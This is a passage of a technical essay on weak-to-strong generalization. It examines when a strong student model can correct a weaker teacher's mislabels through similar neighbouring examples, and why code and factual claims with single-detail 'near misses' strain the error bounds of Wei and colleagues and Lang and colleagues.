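# When one detail decides whether code or a factual claim is correct: label discontinuity and the limits of correcting errors from neighbouring examples

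## How a student can correct its teacher, and why neighbouring examples matter

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model becomes more accurate than the source of the labels it was trained on. That source, called the teacher, may be a small language model, a person or a one-line rule. It labels each example in a collection, marking a film review "positive" or "negative", for instance, or an answer "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers call these pseudolabels because nobody has checked them against the truth and some are wrong. The student is a more capable model that learns to predict the pseudolabels and never sees the true labels.

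In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on the labels of much smaller ones. The large models beat their teachers in almost every setting, though by very uneven margins. The study describes imitation as an obvious way for the method to fail, since a capable enough student could reproduce all of the teacher's pseudolabels, including the wrong ones, and training rewards it for doing so. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the term pseudolabel correction for the part of the improvement that comes from the student getting right some of the examples that the teacher got wrong.

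Burns and colleagues suggested informally that a strong student model can correct its teacher because it already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase of learning from general text. On this account, the teacher's labels need only draw that knowledge out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical account along these lines for small neural networks. Lang and colleagues instead start their explanation from the similarity between examples.

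### Why an isolated mistake is hard to copy

Suppose ten sentences all say, in slightly different words, that a film was a waste of an evening, and the teacher labels nine of them negative and one positive. Suppose also that the student represents the ten so similarly that it must give them all the same label. Answering "negative" contradicts the teacher once, while answering "positive" contradicts it nine times. Training penalises each disagreement, so the student settles on "negative" and labels the tenth sentence correctly, even though the teacher got it wrong. The student can do this without detecting that the tenth pseudolabel was wrong, because it cannot fit that label without contradicting the other nine.

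The ten sentences form a neighbourhood, the set of examples that count as close to a given one. The theorist chooses what counts as close. For text, Lang and colleagues mention paraphrases, or texts that lie near each other in a model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes from the text. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described the same process for models trained on a previous model's predictions, and proved that under certain conditions the correctly labelled neighbours "denoise" the incorrectly labelled ones.

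A teacher that is a rule or a trained model gives the same wrong answer to the same example every time, as Lang and colleagues point out. Asking for the label again and taking the majority, which could fix random errors, therefore doesn't help, and any correction has to come from other examples that the teacher labels correctly. Those examples need not appear in the training data. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with an image generator. For images that a classifier had mislabelled, they searched everything the generator could produce and found close neighbours that the classifier labelled correctly, whereas the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. Their argument concerns the whole range of possible examples, and it relies on the student generalising from the sample to the rest.

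### Film reviews, where the mechanism works

Lang and colleagues tested their account on IMDb film reviews. The teacher was a deliberately crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurred more often. It gave no label when the counts were equal, as they were in about 94% of reviews. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into numbers reflecting its meaning.

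In one of their examples, a reviewer who did not enjoy a film writes that watching it was "an incredible burden", and the rule wrongly labels the review positive. If the phrase is "a horrible burden" instead, the rule correctly labels it negative. A student that responds to the meaning of the passage will have difficulty distinguishing the two versions, and if it gives both the same label, it must disagree with the teacher on one of them. Most negative reviews containing either word are labelled correctly, so the student will disagree with the teacher less often if it labels both versions negative.

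Among truly negative reviews that the rule covered, the teacher was right 89.5% of the time and the student 95.5%, so more than half of the teacher's errors disappeared. Among positive reviews, the teacher scored 67.1% and the student 69.1%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. The teacher had mislabelled a third of these positive reviews, so correct labels had a much smaller majority. Lang and colleagues also measured weaker links between the correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews. A capable student therefore does not always correct its teacher, even on a task that suits correction.

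The choice of student also matters. Lang and colleagues trained a second student given only the words in each review, without their order or meaning. It matched the teacher's accuracy, at 89.5% and 67.1%. Such a student can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and so treat the two burdens as opposites. Two examples that look alike to a human reader may still have no influence on each other if the student can easily tell them apart.

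Film reviews also suit this mechanism because a small change in wording seldom alters the true verdict. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, took the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and had a language model propose ten replacements for one of the adjectives, such as "brilliant", "stylish" and "charming". A second model rated all ten versions positive. Hardly anybody writes "a boring, witty, seductive movie". Some small changes do reverse the verdict, however, such as replacing "funny" with "bleak" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior".

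Changing one word is less likely to reverse the verdict of a whole review than that of a single phrase, because reviews are repetitive. The IMDb reviews used in *CORE* (2022), a study of automatic text editing, average 233 words. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to reverse a review's verdict without unnecessary changes, and the workers typically had to rewrite a few sentences. A student will therefore rarely go wrong by treating reviews that differ by one word as the same review.

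### Two examples where one detail decides

Many other tasks lack this redundancy. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to make small edits to test questions that would change the right answer. To turn one negative film review into a positive one, they had to change several phrases together. But in a task about the order of events, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career was enough, and in a task that pairs sentences with photographs, changing "two" dogs to "three" made a true description false. Hahn and colleagues found the same in a task that asks whether one statement follows from another. A passage about Steve Jobs's resignation supports the statement that Jobs worked for Apple, but changing "Apple" to "Google" makes the statement unsupported.

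Computer code and factual claims are full of such details. Take a request for a Python function that adds up the first n numbers in a list, and this answer to it:

```python
def sum_first(numbers, n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

Python counts positions in a list from zero, and `range(n)` runs from zero up to, but not including, n. The loop therefore visits n numbers, and the function is correct. If `range(n)` becomes `range(n-1)`, the loop stops one number early. For the list 4, 7, 2 and n equal to 3, the original returns 13 and the altered version returns 11. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. It is easy to miss when reading the code and sometimes when testing it, because some inputs give the same result in both versions. For the list 4, 7, 0, both return 11.

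If the question is where and when the mathematician Ada Lovelace died, a correct answer is "Ada Lovelace died in London in 1852." The answer contains a name, a place and a year, and an error in any of them makes it false. It would be false if it gave the year as 1853, the place as Paris, or the name as Charles Babbage, who worked with Lovelace and died in 1871.

The altered function and the altered sentences are near misses, which are incorrect answers that differ from a correct one in a single detail. Other small changes are label-preserving edits, which leave a correct answer correct. Renaming the variable `total` doesn't break the function, and "In 1852, Ada Lovelace died in London" is as true as the original sentence. The size of an edit doesn't show which kind it is, since renaming the variable changes more characters than the off-by-one error does.

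Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question in their data into several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The same convention suits code and factual claims. The label then applies to the question and answer together, and a neighbouring example may differ in either or both. If the request changes to "add up the first n numbers, leaving out the last of them", the version with `range(n)` becomes incorrect even though the code is the same. If the code also changes to match the new request, the new pair is correct. Likewise, the sentence about Lovelace remains true but becomes an incorrect answer if the question is changed to one about Babbage.

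### What a neighbourhood has to provide

Correct labels can override a teacher's mistake only if an example and its neighbours nearly always have the same true label, and if the neighbourhood includes examples that the teacher labelled correctly. Wei and colleagues assume both by requiring that few neighbouring pairs come from different classes and that small groups of examples have comparatively large neighbourhoods.

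Paraphrases of film reviews come close to meeting both demands. To help ensure this, Lang and colleagues used a classifier trained on true labels to discard any generated paraphrase whose sentiment appeared to have changed. This is reasonable in an experiment that tests whether a theory holds, but it requires a source of fairly reliable labels, which is missing in the situations where one would want to rely on the theory.

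Suppose the neighbourhood of `sum_first` consists of ten versions, including the original, that differ by a character or two. Only the original works, and the teacher labels all ten accurately. A student that must give them all the same label will choose "incorrect", because that contradicts the teacher only once. Minimising disagreement in this way corrected the teacher's label for the tenth film review, but here it makes the student mislabel the one version that works.

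In a more ordinary case, the teacher reads too quickly and labels both `range(n)` and `range(n-1)` correct. The student can then agree with the teacher on both by treating the two functions alike, so the mechanism doesn't push it towards the correct labels.

The natural remedy is to shrink the neighbourhood until it contains only harmless changes, such as new variable names or different spacing, so that all its examples have the same correct label. But a teacher that overlooked the `n-1` in one copy of the function will probably overlook it in a copy with renamed variables. The whole neighbourhood will then carry the same wrong pseudolabel, and the student will have no correct labels nearby to learn from. It is an open question whether another definition of closeness would avoid both problems for code and for factual claims, and it cannot be answered from the film reviews.

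### Supervising work that nobody can fully check

This matters in practice because people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues presented their experiments as an analogy for that situation, with the small model standing in for the human. They gave the example of a million lines of complicated code, which a human supervisor could not reliably judge to be safe to run or faithful to the user's intentions.

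A real case has since occurred in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Specialists found the manuscripts hard to assess because there were so many. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty and found that only one included a computer-checkable formal proof, and another mathematician said that just reading the list of summaries was overwhelming.

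If supervisors' labels are least reliable on details of this kind, it would be useful for a strong student to correct them. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to reduce the need for correction by discarding doubtful labels before training. It uses a predictor that estimates which labels are right from the teacher's internal states, so it helps only to the extent that those states carry some trace of the mistake. Testing the student afterwards may not be possible either, since *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that people cannot directly measure how well training has carried over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. For such tasks, confidence that a student has corrected its teacher would have to rest partly on an argument about why correction should occur. If that argument relies on neighbouring examples, its strength depends on how accurate its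 assumptions about the neighbourhoods are.

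## Where the error bounds require neighbours to share a label

Wei and colleagues, and later Lang and colleagues, used the argument about neighbours to prove error bounds, which are upper limits on how often the student can be wrong. Each bound is useful only if the student gives most neighbours the same label, and each gets weaker as more neighbours have different true labels.

### A bound with an explicit price for label flips

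Wei and colleagues define B(x) as the set of everything that a permitted small change can turn an example x into. For a program, B(x) might contain every version that differs from it by one edit. Two examples are neighbours if their sets overlap, so neighbouring programs could then be up to two edits apart.

The theorem assumes that the data satisfy expansion and separation. A class has (a, c)-expansion if, for every group that makes up at most a fraction a of the class, the group's neighbours within the class make up a fraction at least c times as large, capped at the whole class. For example, if c = 5 and a is at least 0.02, any group containing 2% of the correct programs must have neighbours that contain at least 10% of them. Separation with failure rate μ means that fewer than a fraction μ of all examples x have anything in B(x) with a different true label.

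Expansion has to hold only for groups no larger than the teacher's set of mistakes in its worst class. Those mistakes must make up less than a third of that class, and c must be greater than 3. Under these conditions,

student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

The first term shrinks as neighbourhoods get larger. If c were 3 or less, this term alone would be at least as large as the teacher's error, so the bound could not show an improvement. The second term is the amount that label flips add to the bound.

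The student in this theorem is the classifier that minimizes a training objective with two penalties. One is for disagreeing with the teacher, and the other is for inconsistency, meaning the share of examples x for which the student's label changes somewhere within B(x).

A counting argument shows why expansion limits the student's error. Suppose that the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, that c = 5, and that the student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the teacher on 10% of examples. This student cannot have copied the teacher's mistakes on 4% of examples. If it had, then by expansion those examples would have same-class neighbours making up at least 20% of the data. The teacher mislabelled only 10% of the data, so it must have labelled neighbours amounting to at least 10% of the data correctly. Because the student is consistent, it would give each of these neighbours the same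 wrong label as the copied mistake beside it, and so disagree with the teacher on all of them. It would also disagree on the 6% of examples where it corrected the teacher. The total disagreement would be at least 16%, which contradicts the assumed 10%.

The same arithmetic rules out any copied share above 2.5%. The student also can't have added more new mistakes than it copied, because its disagreement with the teacher would again exceed 10%. Its total error is therefore at most 5%, the first term of the bound.

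In this argument an error passes from one example to its neighbour only because both have the same true label. Wei and colleagues secure this by definition, since the neighbourhoods in this step contain only examples of one class. The failure rate μ comes in afterwards, through the training objective. With c = 5, the objective is

1.5 × disagreement with the teacher + 2.5 × inconsistency − teacher error

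Wei and colleagues prove that no classifier's true error can exceed its value on this objective. The student has the lowest value of any classifier, so its error can't exceed a perfect classifier's value. A perfect classifier disagrees with the teacher on 10% of examples and is inconsistent wherever the true label flips, so its value is at most 0.05 + 2.5μ. This bound is below the teacher's error of 0.1 only if μ is below 0.02.

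The training objective also explains why the guarantee stops holding at that point. An exact copy of the teacher has an error of 0.1, so its objective value is at least 0.1. Once μ reaches 0.02, the true labelling can also have a value of 0.1, and training may no longer favour it over the copy.

In general, improvement requires μ to be below e(c − 3)/(2c), where e is the teacher's error. This threshold is always less than half of e. The theorem also caps c at 1 divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class. For a teacher with 10% error, c is therefore capped at 10 or less, and the threshold is at most 3.5%. For any teacher, the threshold is at most 1/24, or about 4.2%.

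Wei and colleagues expected μ to be "small or negligible", which is reasonable for the images they studied. In their image-generator experiment, the classifier mislabelled about 6% of the images. About 20% of the images they sampled had a neighbour among those mistakes, so the neighbourhood of the mistakes was roughly three times as large as the set of mistakes itself. The neighbours differed from the original images by an average of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers judged them very similar by eye.

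Penalising inconsistency also helped in some of their experiments. When a model trained on plain handwritten digits classified digits on varied backgrounds, the penalty raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 79.8%. In a test with photographs of objects, the penalty raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Pictures that look like a picture of a dog usually show a dog too, but a program that works can look almost identical to one that doesn't. Suppose that half of the examples are correct programs and that B(x) contains every one-character edit of x. Almost every working program has a one-character edit that breaks it, such as replacing `+=` with `-=` in `sum_first`. Nearly all the correct programs therefore count towards μ, which is about 0.5 even before the incorrect programs are considered. The bound on the student's error is then 130%, which is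 no constraint because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

This way of counting is harsh, because a single edit that flips the label makes an example count as inconsistent, even if nobody ever writes the edited version. The proof can be relaxed by comparing the student with a labelling that marks rare near misses as correct, instead of with the true labelling. Suppose that near misses make up 1% of the data and that relabelling them removes every inconsistency. The new labelling then differs from the teacher's labels on at most 11% of examples, and its value on the objective is at most 0.065. The student's error is therefore at most 6.5%, which is better than the teacher's 10%. But a student could stay within that limit while getting every near miss wrong, so this guarantee is of little use to someone who cares about off-by-one errors.

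### Separation as a condition on margin and smoothness

Separation is closely related to margin and smoothness, two standard ideas in machine learning. A classifier usually computes a numerical score and converts it into a label, for example by calling positive scores "correct" and negative ones "incorrect". The score is Lipschitz with constant L if moving a distance d through the space of examples changes it by at most L × d, so a small L means a smooth score.

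A smooth score can separate the two classes if they are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that when classes are always at least 2r apart, some score with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r around each example classifies every example correctly, even after the example is shifted by up to r.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training examples of different classes are very close together, a classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant near them. For example, if the score must be at least 1 for a working program and at most −1 for a broken program at distance d from it, the score must change at a rate of at least 2/d between them.

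These statements are about scores, because labels themselves can't change gradually. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that classifiers in general are discontinuous by design, so no finite Lipschitz constant describes them. An example's margin, meaning its distance from the nearest point where the label changes, does change gradually, because moving the example changes its margin by at most the distance moved. Separation requires that, under the true labelling, all but a fraction μ of examples have a margin larger than the reach of B(x). The margin of `sum_first` is one character when measured in edits, but it could be much larger when measured between a model's internal representations, if the model places working and broken programs far apart.

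Wei and colleagues also use a margin to get from the whole range of possible examples to a finite training set. They take it from *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019), which calls it the all-layer margin. A neural network computes its output in layers, each working on the numbers that the previous layer produced. The all-layer margin is the size of the smallest combined disturbance to all the layers that makes the network give a wrong label, with each layer's disturbance measured in proportion to the size of the numbers entering it. The margin is zero if the network already gives a wrong label.

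For their own theorem, Wei and colleagues take the smallest all-layer margin anywhere in B(x), measured against the label the student gives x. They prove that the student's inconsistency on all possible examples is at most the share of the n training examples whose margin is no greater than a chosen threshold t, plus a term proportional to 1/(t√n) and a small remainder.

A student that correctly distinguishes a program from a near miss within B(x) has a margin of zero there, so that program always counts against it. If the near miss lies just outside B(x), the margin may be positive but small, because the score has to change quickly nearby. The threshold t must then be small too, and halving t quadruples the number of training examples needed to keep the second term the same size. Near misses can therefore increase the number of examples the guarantee requires even when they don't strictly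 violate separation.

### A bound that looks at one class at a time

Lang and colleagues call a student η-robust at an example if it has a probability of at most η of labelling a randomly drawn neighbour differently from that example. The student therefore doesn't have to be consistent across every possible small change. Neighbours are drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the data, so a bug that programmers often make counts for more than one that nobody makes.

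This version of expansion connects two groups within one class. Suppose the teacher pseudolabelled 90% of the correct programs correctly and 10% wrongly. Expansion with constant c means that if a set contains some share of the correctly pseudolabelled programs, its neighbours must include more than c times that share of the wrongly pseudolabelled ones. With c = 0.8, a set containing half of the correctly pseudolabelled programs must have more than 40% of the wrongly pseudolabelled ones as neighbours. The condition applies only to sets that contain more than a share q of the correctly pseudolabelled programs and on which some possible student is both right and η-robust.

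Their Theorem B.1 uses four quantities, all measured within a single class. The teacher's error rate is α, the student's error rate on the true labels is the quantity to be limited, D is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and N is the share at which the student is not η-robust. The bound is

student error ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αN) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

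It applies if the student disagrees with the teacher, or is not η-robust, on at most a fraction 1 − q − α of the examples.

The proof starts from the correctly pseudolabelled examples on which the student is right and η-robust. By expansion, these have many neighbours among the examples that the teacher mislabelled, and the student gives enough of those neighbours the same label. Let x be one of these neighbours and x′ the correctly pseudolabelled example next to it. The student gives both the true label of x′. The proof then takes y(x) = y(x′), where y is the true label, because both examples lie in the same class. The student must therefore be right about x. The rest of the proof counts how many of these corrections there must be.

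That equality requires no assumption about how often labels flip. The theorem handles each class separately, so a working program and a broken one never appear together in this step, and the bound contains no μ. Label flips still have an effect through N. A perfect student gives every example its true label, so its predictions for neighbouring examples differ exactly where the true labels differ. It is not η-robust at any example where more than a fraction η of the neighbours belong to the other class.

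A student that makes no errors tests whether the theorem can guarantee improvement in the best possible case. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.1 and c = 0.8, which is close to what Lang and colleagues measured for negative film reviews. A perfect student then disagrees with the teacher on 10% of examples. If N is zero, the bound on the student's error is about 4.4%. Each additional percentage point of non-robust examples adds about 0.2 points, and at N = 0.2875 the bound reaches the teacher's 10%. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only if fewer than about 29% of the examples in the class have too many neighbours with the other label. Even with c = 1, the highest value possible here, the limit is 40%. If c is below about 0.53, the theorem guarantees no improvement even when no labels flip.

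This is much more tolerant than the earlier bound, in which each percentage point of μ adds 2.5 points at c = 5, though the comparison is rough because the two values of c measure different things. The more lenient way of counting flips also matters, because under η-robustness one rare near miss no longer makes an example count as non-robust.

The average rate of label flips gives a quick check. If a random neighbour of a random example has a different true label 2% of the time, and η is 0.1, then at most 20% of examples can have more than a tenth of their neighbours in the other class, which is within the 29% limit. At an average rate of 5%, up to 50% of examples could, so whether the guarantee applies depends on whether the flips are concentrated around a few examples or spread over many.

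A larger η would make a perfect student count as robust at more examples, but the theorem requires a stronger condition, called robust expansion, which becomes harder to satisfy as η grows. Lang and colleagues treat examples as points in a network and link neighbours, weighting each link by the product of the two examples' probabilities. To measure the robust neighbourhood of a set, they ignore up to a share η of the weight of its links, choosing which to ignore so that the remaining links reach as few of the mislabelled examples as possible.

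Links to the other class make this easier. Suppose η is 0.2 and a set of working programs has 75% of its link weight going to correctly pseudolabelled working programs and 25% to mislabelled ones. The remaining links must carry 80% of the weight, but links to correctly pseudolabelled programs supply only 75%. The other 5% must come from links to mislabelled programs, so the robust neighbourhood still contains some of these programs, about a fifth of them if the weight is evenly spread.

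Suppose instead that half of the weight goes to broken programs and the rest is divided as before. The broken programs supply 50% and the correctly pseudolabelled ones 37.5%, so together they exceed 80% without any mislabelled programs. The set's robust neighbourhood among the mislabelled programs is then empty and expansion falls to zero, although the set still has mislabelled neighbours.

η can therefore be too small or too large. If every working program has the same share of broken neighbours, η must be at least that share for a perfect student to count as robust. Robust expansion is above zero only if mislabelled working programs account for more than a share η of the link weight. Both conditions can hold only if a working program has more working neighbours that the teacher labelled broken than neighbours that are broken. With a teacher error of 10%, spread evenly over the neighbourhoods,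 this is impossible once broken programs make up more than about 9% of the neighbours.

### When opposite labels pair off

Label flips weaken the guarantee, and under a stronger condition they also force the student to make mistakes. Suppose that some of the data can be divided into pairs of neighbours, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and that both members are equally common. A student that gives both members of every pair the same label is wrong about exactly one of them, and so about half of the paired data, whatever labels the teacher supplied. If the pairs contain 30% of all examples, the student's error is at least 15%, which is worse than a teacher's error of 10%.

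When one member of a pair is more common than the other, the student minimises its error by giving both the more common member's label. The unavoidable error is then the probability of the rarer member, so rare near misses reduce overall accuracy only slightly, as in the case where they made up 1% of the data.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives a general version of this argument for an adversary who can shift every example by a limited distance before it is classified. One can calculate the lowest error that any classifier could achieve by matching nearby examples from opposite classes. The lowest possible error rose to the level of guessing at a much larger shift for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, than for collections of digits and clothing, which implies that the classes in CIFAR-10 are further apart. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial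 Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes such limits as applying to arbitrary models. Making the student larger or training it better can't overcome them while it still has to give both examples in each pair the same label.

A student that doesn't always give both members of a pair the same label can do better, but only by being less consistent. For each pair, it either makes at least one mistake or gives the two members different labels. If pairs make up 60% of the data and the student's error is 5%, the pairs with a mistake contain at most 10% of the data. The student must give different labels to the two members of every other pair, so its label changes between neighbours for at least 50% of all examples. A student therefore can't be both highly accurate on near misses and highly robust if the neighbourhoods are full of near misses.

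### What a failed condition leaves open

When μ is too large, or too many examples are non-robust, the guarantee no longer holds. Correction may still be possible, because both theorems give conditions that are sufficient for improvement without showing that they are necessary. The bounds can also be well above the real error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), a study of cell nuclei in brain images, reports that a bound of this kind was 0.32 for its student model, whose observed error was 0.17.

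A condition may also fail for one neighbourhood and hold for another. When Lang and colleagues adapted the older theorem to film reviews, with paraphrases as neighbours, it needed an expansion above 0.49 among the positive reviews, and they measured 0.32. They noted that the theorem might still apply with a different choice of neighbourhood. For code and factual claims too, whether a condition holds may depend on which examples count as neighbours.

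Finally, a student may correct its teacher without relying on neighbours. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a proof of weak-to-strong generalization based on feature learning, the process by which a network learns to detect useful patterns in its input. A student that has learned to work out how many times a loop runs could label `range(n)` and `range(n-1)` differently, and the pairing argument would not apply to it. But being able to tell these near misses apart would also remove the pressure that was supposed to stop the student from imitating the teacher.

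## How large a neighbourhood can be before labels flip

The most obvious way to change a neighbourhood is to change its radius. A larger radius includes more examples that the teacher labelled correctly, but also more with a different true label. Whether any radius works depends on two distances.

An example's flip distance is the distance to the nearest example with a different true label, which is its margin under the true labelling. Its correction distance is how far a neighbourhood must extend to contain enough examples of the same class that the teacher labelled correctly. A usable radius must be at least the correction distance and less than the flip distance for nearly all examples. If the correction distance is larger, no radius can meet both conditions.

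The number of neighbours needed to correct mistakes depends on the theorem. Wei and colleagues require a group of mistakes to have more than three times as many neighbours in its own class as it has members, so the correction distance is strictly a property of groups. Labels should not flip within B(x), but two examples are neighbours whenever their sets overlap, so if B(x) has radius r, neighbours can be up to 2r apart. It is therefore enough for r to be less than the flip distance and for 2r to be at least the correction distance.

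### Two clouds of points with a gap between them

Wei and colleagues give an example in which a radius can meet both demands. Each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. In every direction, the points follow a bell curve around the centre of the class, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If B(x) has a radius of half a standard deviation, or 1/(2√d), neighbours can be up to one standard deviation apart. Any group that makes up at most half of a class then has a neighbourhood at least 1.5 times its size.

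That is too little for correcting a teacher, which requires a factor above 3. Tripling the radius, so that neighbours can be three standard deviations apart, gives a factor of 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class. The hardest group of that size to expand consists of the points more than one standard deviation from the centre in some chosen direction. Its neighbourhood extends to two standard deviations beyond the centre on the other side and contains about 98% of the class.

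Label flips stay rare if the class centres are far enough apart. Suppose two equally common classes have centres eight standard deviations apart, and the label changes halfway between them. B(x) now extends 1.5 standard deviations, so it reaches the other class only from the roughly 0.6% of examples that lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from their own centre in that direction. For a teacher with 10% error, the bound on the student's error is about 5.5%.

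This works even though the examples are far apart. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation along a single direction is 0.01 and the centres are 0.08 apart, but two random examples from the same class are typically 1.4 apart. No two training examples would be neighbours, and grouping them by distance would not recover the classes. Expansion and separation both depend on the spread along a single direction, which is much smaller than the distance between two examples.

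### Majority vote, where the classes touch

Now suppose each example is a random string of 1,600 bits, labelled 1 if more than half the bits are ones. The distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The number of ones also follows a bell curve, with an average of 800 and a standard deviation of 20, but there is no gap between the classes.

The tenth of the label-1 class with the most ones consists of strings with about 833 or more. For this group to grow fivefold, its neighbours must include half of the class, down to strings with about 814 ones. Neighbours must therefore be able to differ in about 19 bits, so B(x) must allow about 10 flips. With 10 flips, B(x) contains a string with the other label whenever x has between 791 and 810 ones, which is true of about 38% of all strings. The bound allows only about 4%, whatever the teacher's error. Some other groups expand even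 more slowly, so 10 flips is a minimum.

A teacher is unlikely to mislabel strings with a large majority, so this group may seem an unfair test. If the teacher instead mislabels only the tenth of each class closest to a tie, B(x) must still allow five or six flips for these mistakes to grow fivefold. That many flips is enough to change the class of about a fifth of all strings.

Allowing only one flip doesn't help either. About 4% of strings have exactly 800 or 801 ones, so a single flip can change their label. With a teacher error of 10%, the bound can tolerate at most 3.5% of such strings, so no radius meets both requirements. Longer strings don't allow a larger neighbourhood, because the number of flips needed for a fivefold expansion and the spread of the vote both grow with the square root of the length, leaving the 38% unchanged. The strings on either side of the class boundary have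 the most common vote counts, whereas in the two-cloud example very few points lay near the boundary.

### Parity, where the shape of the neighbourhood matters more

Parity labels a string by whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the label, and flipping a second bit changes it back. For a string of 10 bits, all 10 neighbours within a radius of one flip have the opposite label. Extending the radius to two adds 45 neighbours with the same label, which outnumber the others by 45 to 10. Extending it to three adds 120 neighbours with the opposite label, so those with the same label are outnumbered by 130 to 45.

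A neighbourhood can include distant strings while leaving out closer ones. Suppose B(x) contains x and the strings two flips away, but not those one flip away. No label flips within B(x), so the failure rate μ is zero. Two strings now count as neighbours if they differ in zero, two or four bits, so each string's neighbourhood contains 256 strings, exactly half of its class. Adding their neighbours to any group of up to 10% of a class therefore makes the group at least five times as large. If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, the theorem guarantees that the student's error is at most 5%.

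But choosing this neighbourhood requires knowing what determines the labels. A student that is consistent across all two-flip edits must give all even strings one label and all odd strings one label, so it can learn only each group's label from the teacher.

Programs have similar pairs of edits. In `sum_first`, one could change `range(n)` to `range(1, n+1)` and `numbers[i]` to `numbers[i-1]`. Either change alone breaks the function, but together they leave it correct. A neighbourhood that contained only such matching pairs would preserve labels, but building it requires understanding what makes the program work.

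### Counting the places where a label can flip

The flip distance shows how close the nearest label flip is, but not how many there are at that distance. For strings of bits, sensitivity counts them:

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here f(x) is the label of x, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is x with only its i-th bit flipped. Average sensitivity is the average of s(f, x) over all strings of a given length. In the 1,600-bit majority vote, a string with 801 ones has a sensitivity of 801, because flipping any of the ones produces a tie. A string with 800 ones has a sensitivity of 800. The average is about 32, although the other 96% of strings have a sensitivity of zero.

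The table compares four ways of labelling random 40-bit strings.

| What determines the label | Strings with the other label one flip away | Average sensitivity | Share of one-flip neighbours with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 100% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Parity of four chosen bits | 100% | 4 | 10% |
| Majority of all 40 bits | 24% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 100% | 40 | 100% |

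If B(x) allows one flip, the second column shows the failure rate μ in Wei and colleagues' theorem. The rate is as high when the first bit decides the label as when full parity does, even though only one neighbour in 40 has the other label in the first-bit case. Under Lang and colleagues' η-robustness with η at 0.1, however, a perfect student would count as robust on every string when the first bit decides, and on none when full parity does.

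A student can correct errors even when every example has a neighbour with the other label. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) labelled 30,000 random 40-bit strings by the parity of four bits and reversed between 5% and 20% of the labels at random. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on these strings. The transformers labelled new strings perfectly and disagreed with about as many training labels as the researchers had reversed, although some began to fit the wrong labels when training continued for much longer.

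Correction was possible because the other 36 bits don't affect the label. Each string therefore belongs to a very large group of strings with the same true label. Strings in this group can differ by as many as 36 flips, far more than the flip distance of one, but only in those 36 positions, which the students had to discover.

The errors in this experiment were random, however, and a teacher's usually aren't. Suppose a teacher mislabelled every string with one particular pattern in the four deciding positions. Its error rate would be only 6.25%, but changing the other 36 bits of such a string would never produce a correctly labelled one. A teacher that overlooks the same off-by-one error whatever the variables are called creates the same problem.

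The result also depended on the type of student. LSTMs, older networks that read a string one symbol at a time, fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and did no better than chance on new strings. When the rule was the parity of all 40 bits and no labels were reversed, the LSTMs learned it easily and the transformers struggled.

### Sensitivity in ordinary language tasks

Words are harder to treat this way than bits. Each word has thousands of possible replacements, most of them implausible in context, and it may be necessary to change a whole phrase to alter the meaning. Hahn and colleagues therefore adapted block sensitivity. For strings of bits, block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping blocks that can each flip the label when changed alone. Their version for text starts with a single block P, which may be a word, a phrase or several separate pieces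 of text:

s(f, x, P) = the variance of f(X), where X is a random text that agrees with x everywhere outside P

The label f is scored from −1 to +1, and likely replacements count for more than unlikely ones. If half of the replacements flip the label from one extreme to the other, the variance is 1. If a tenth of them do, it is 0.36. The block sensitivity of the text is then

bs(f, x) = the largest possible value of s(f, x, P₁) + s(f, x, P₂) + … + s(f, x, Pₖ)

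over all ways of dividing the text into non-overlapping blocks. A text with several places where a plausible change would reverse the label has a high block sensitivity.

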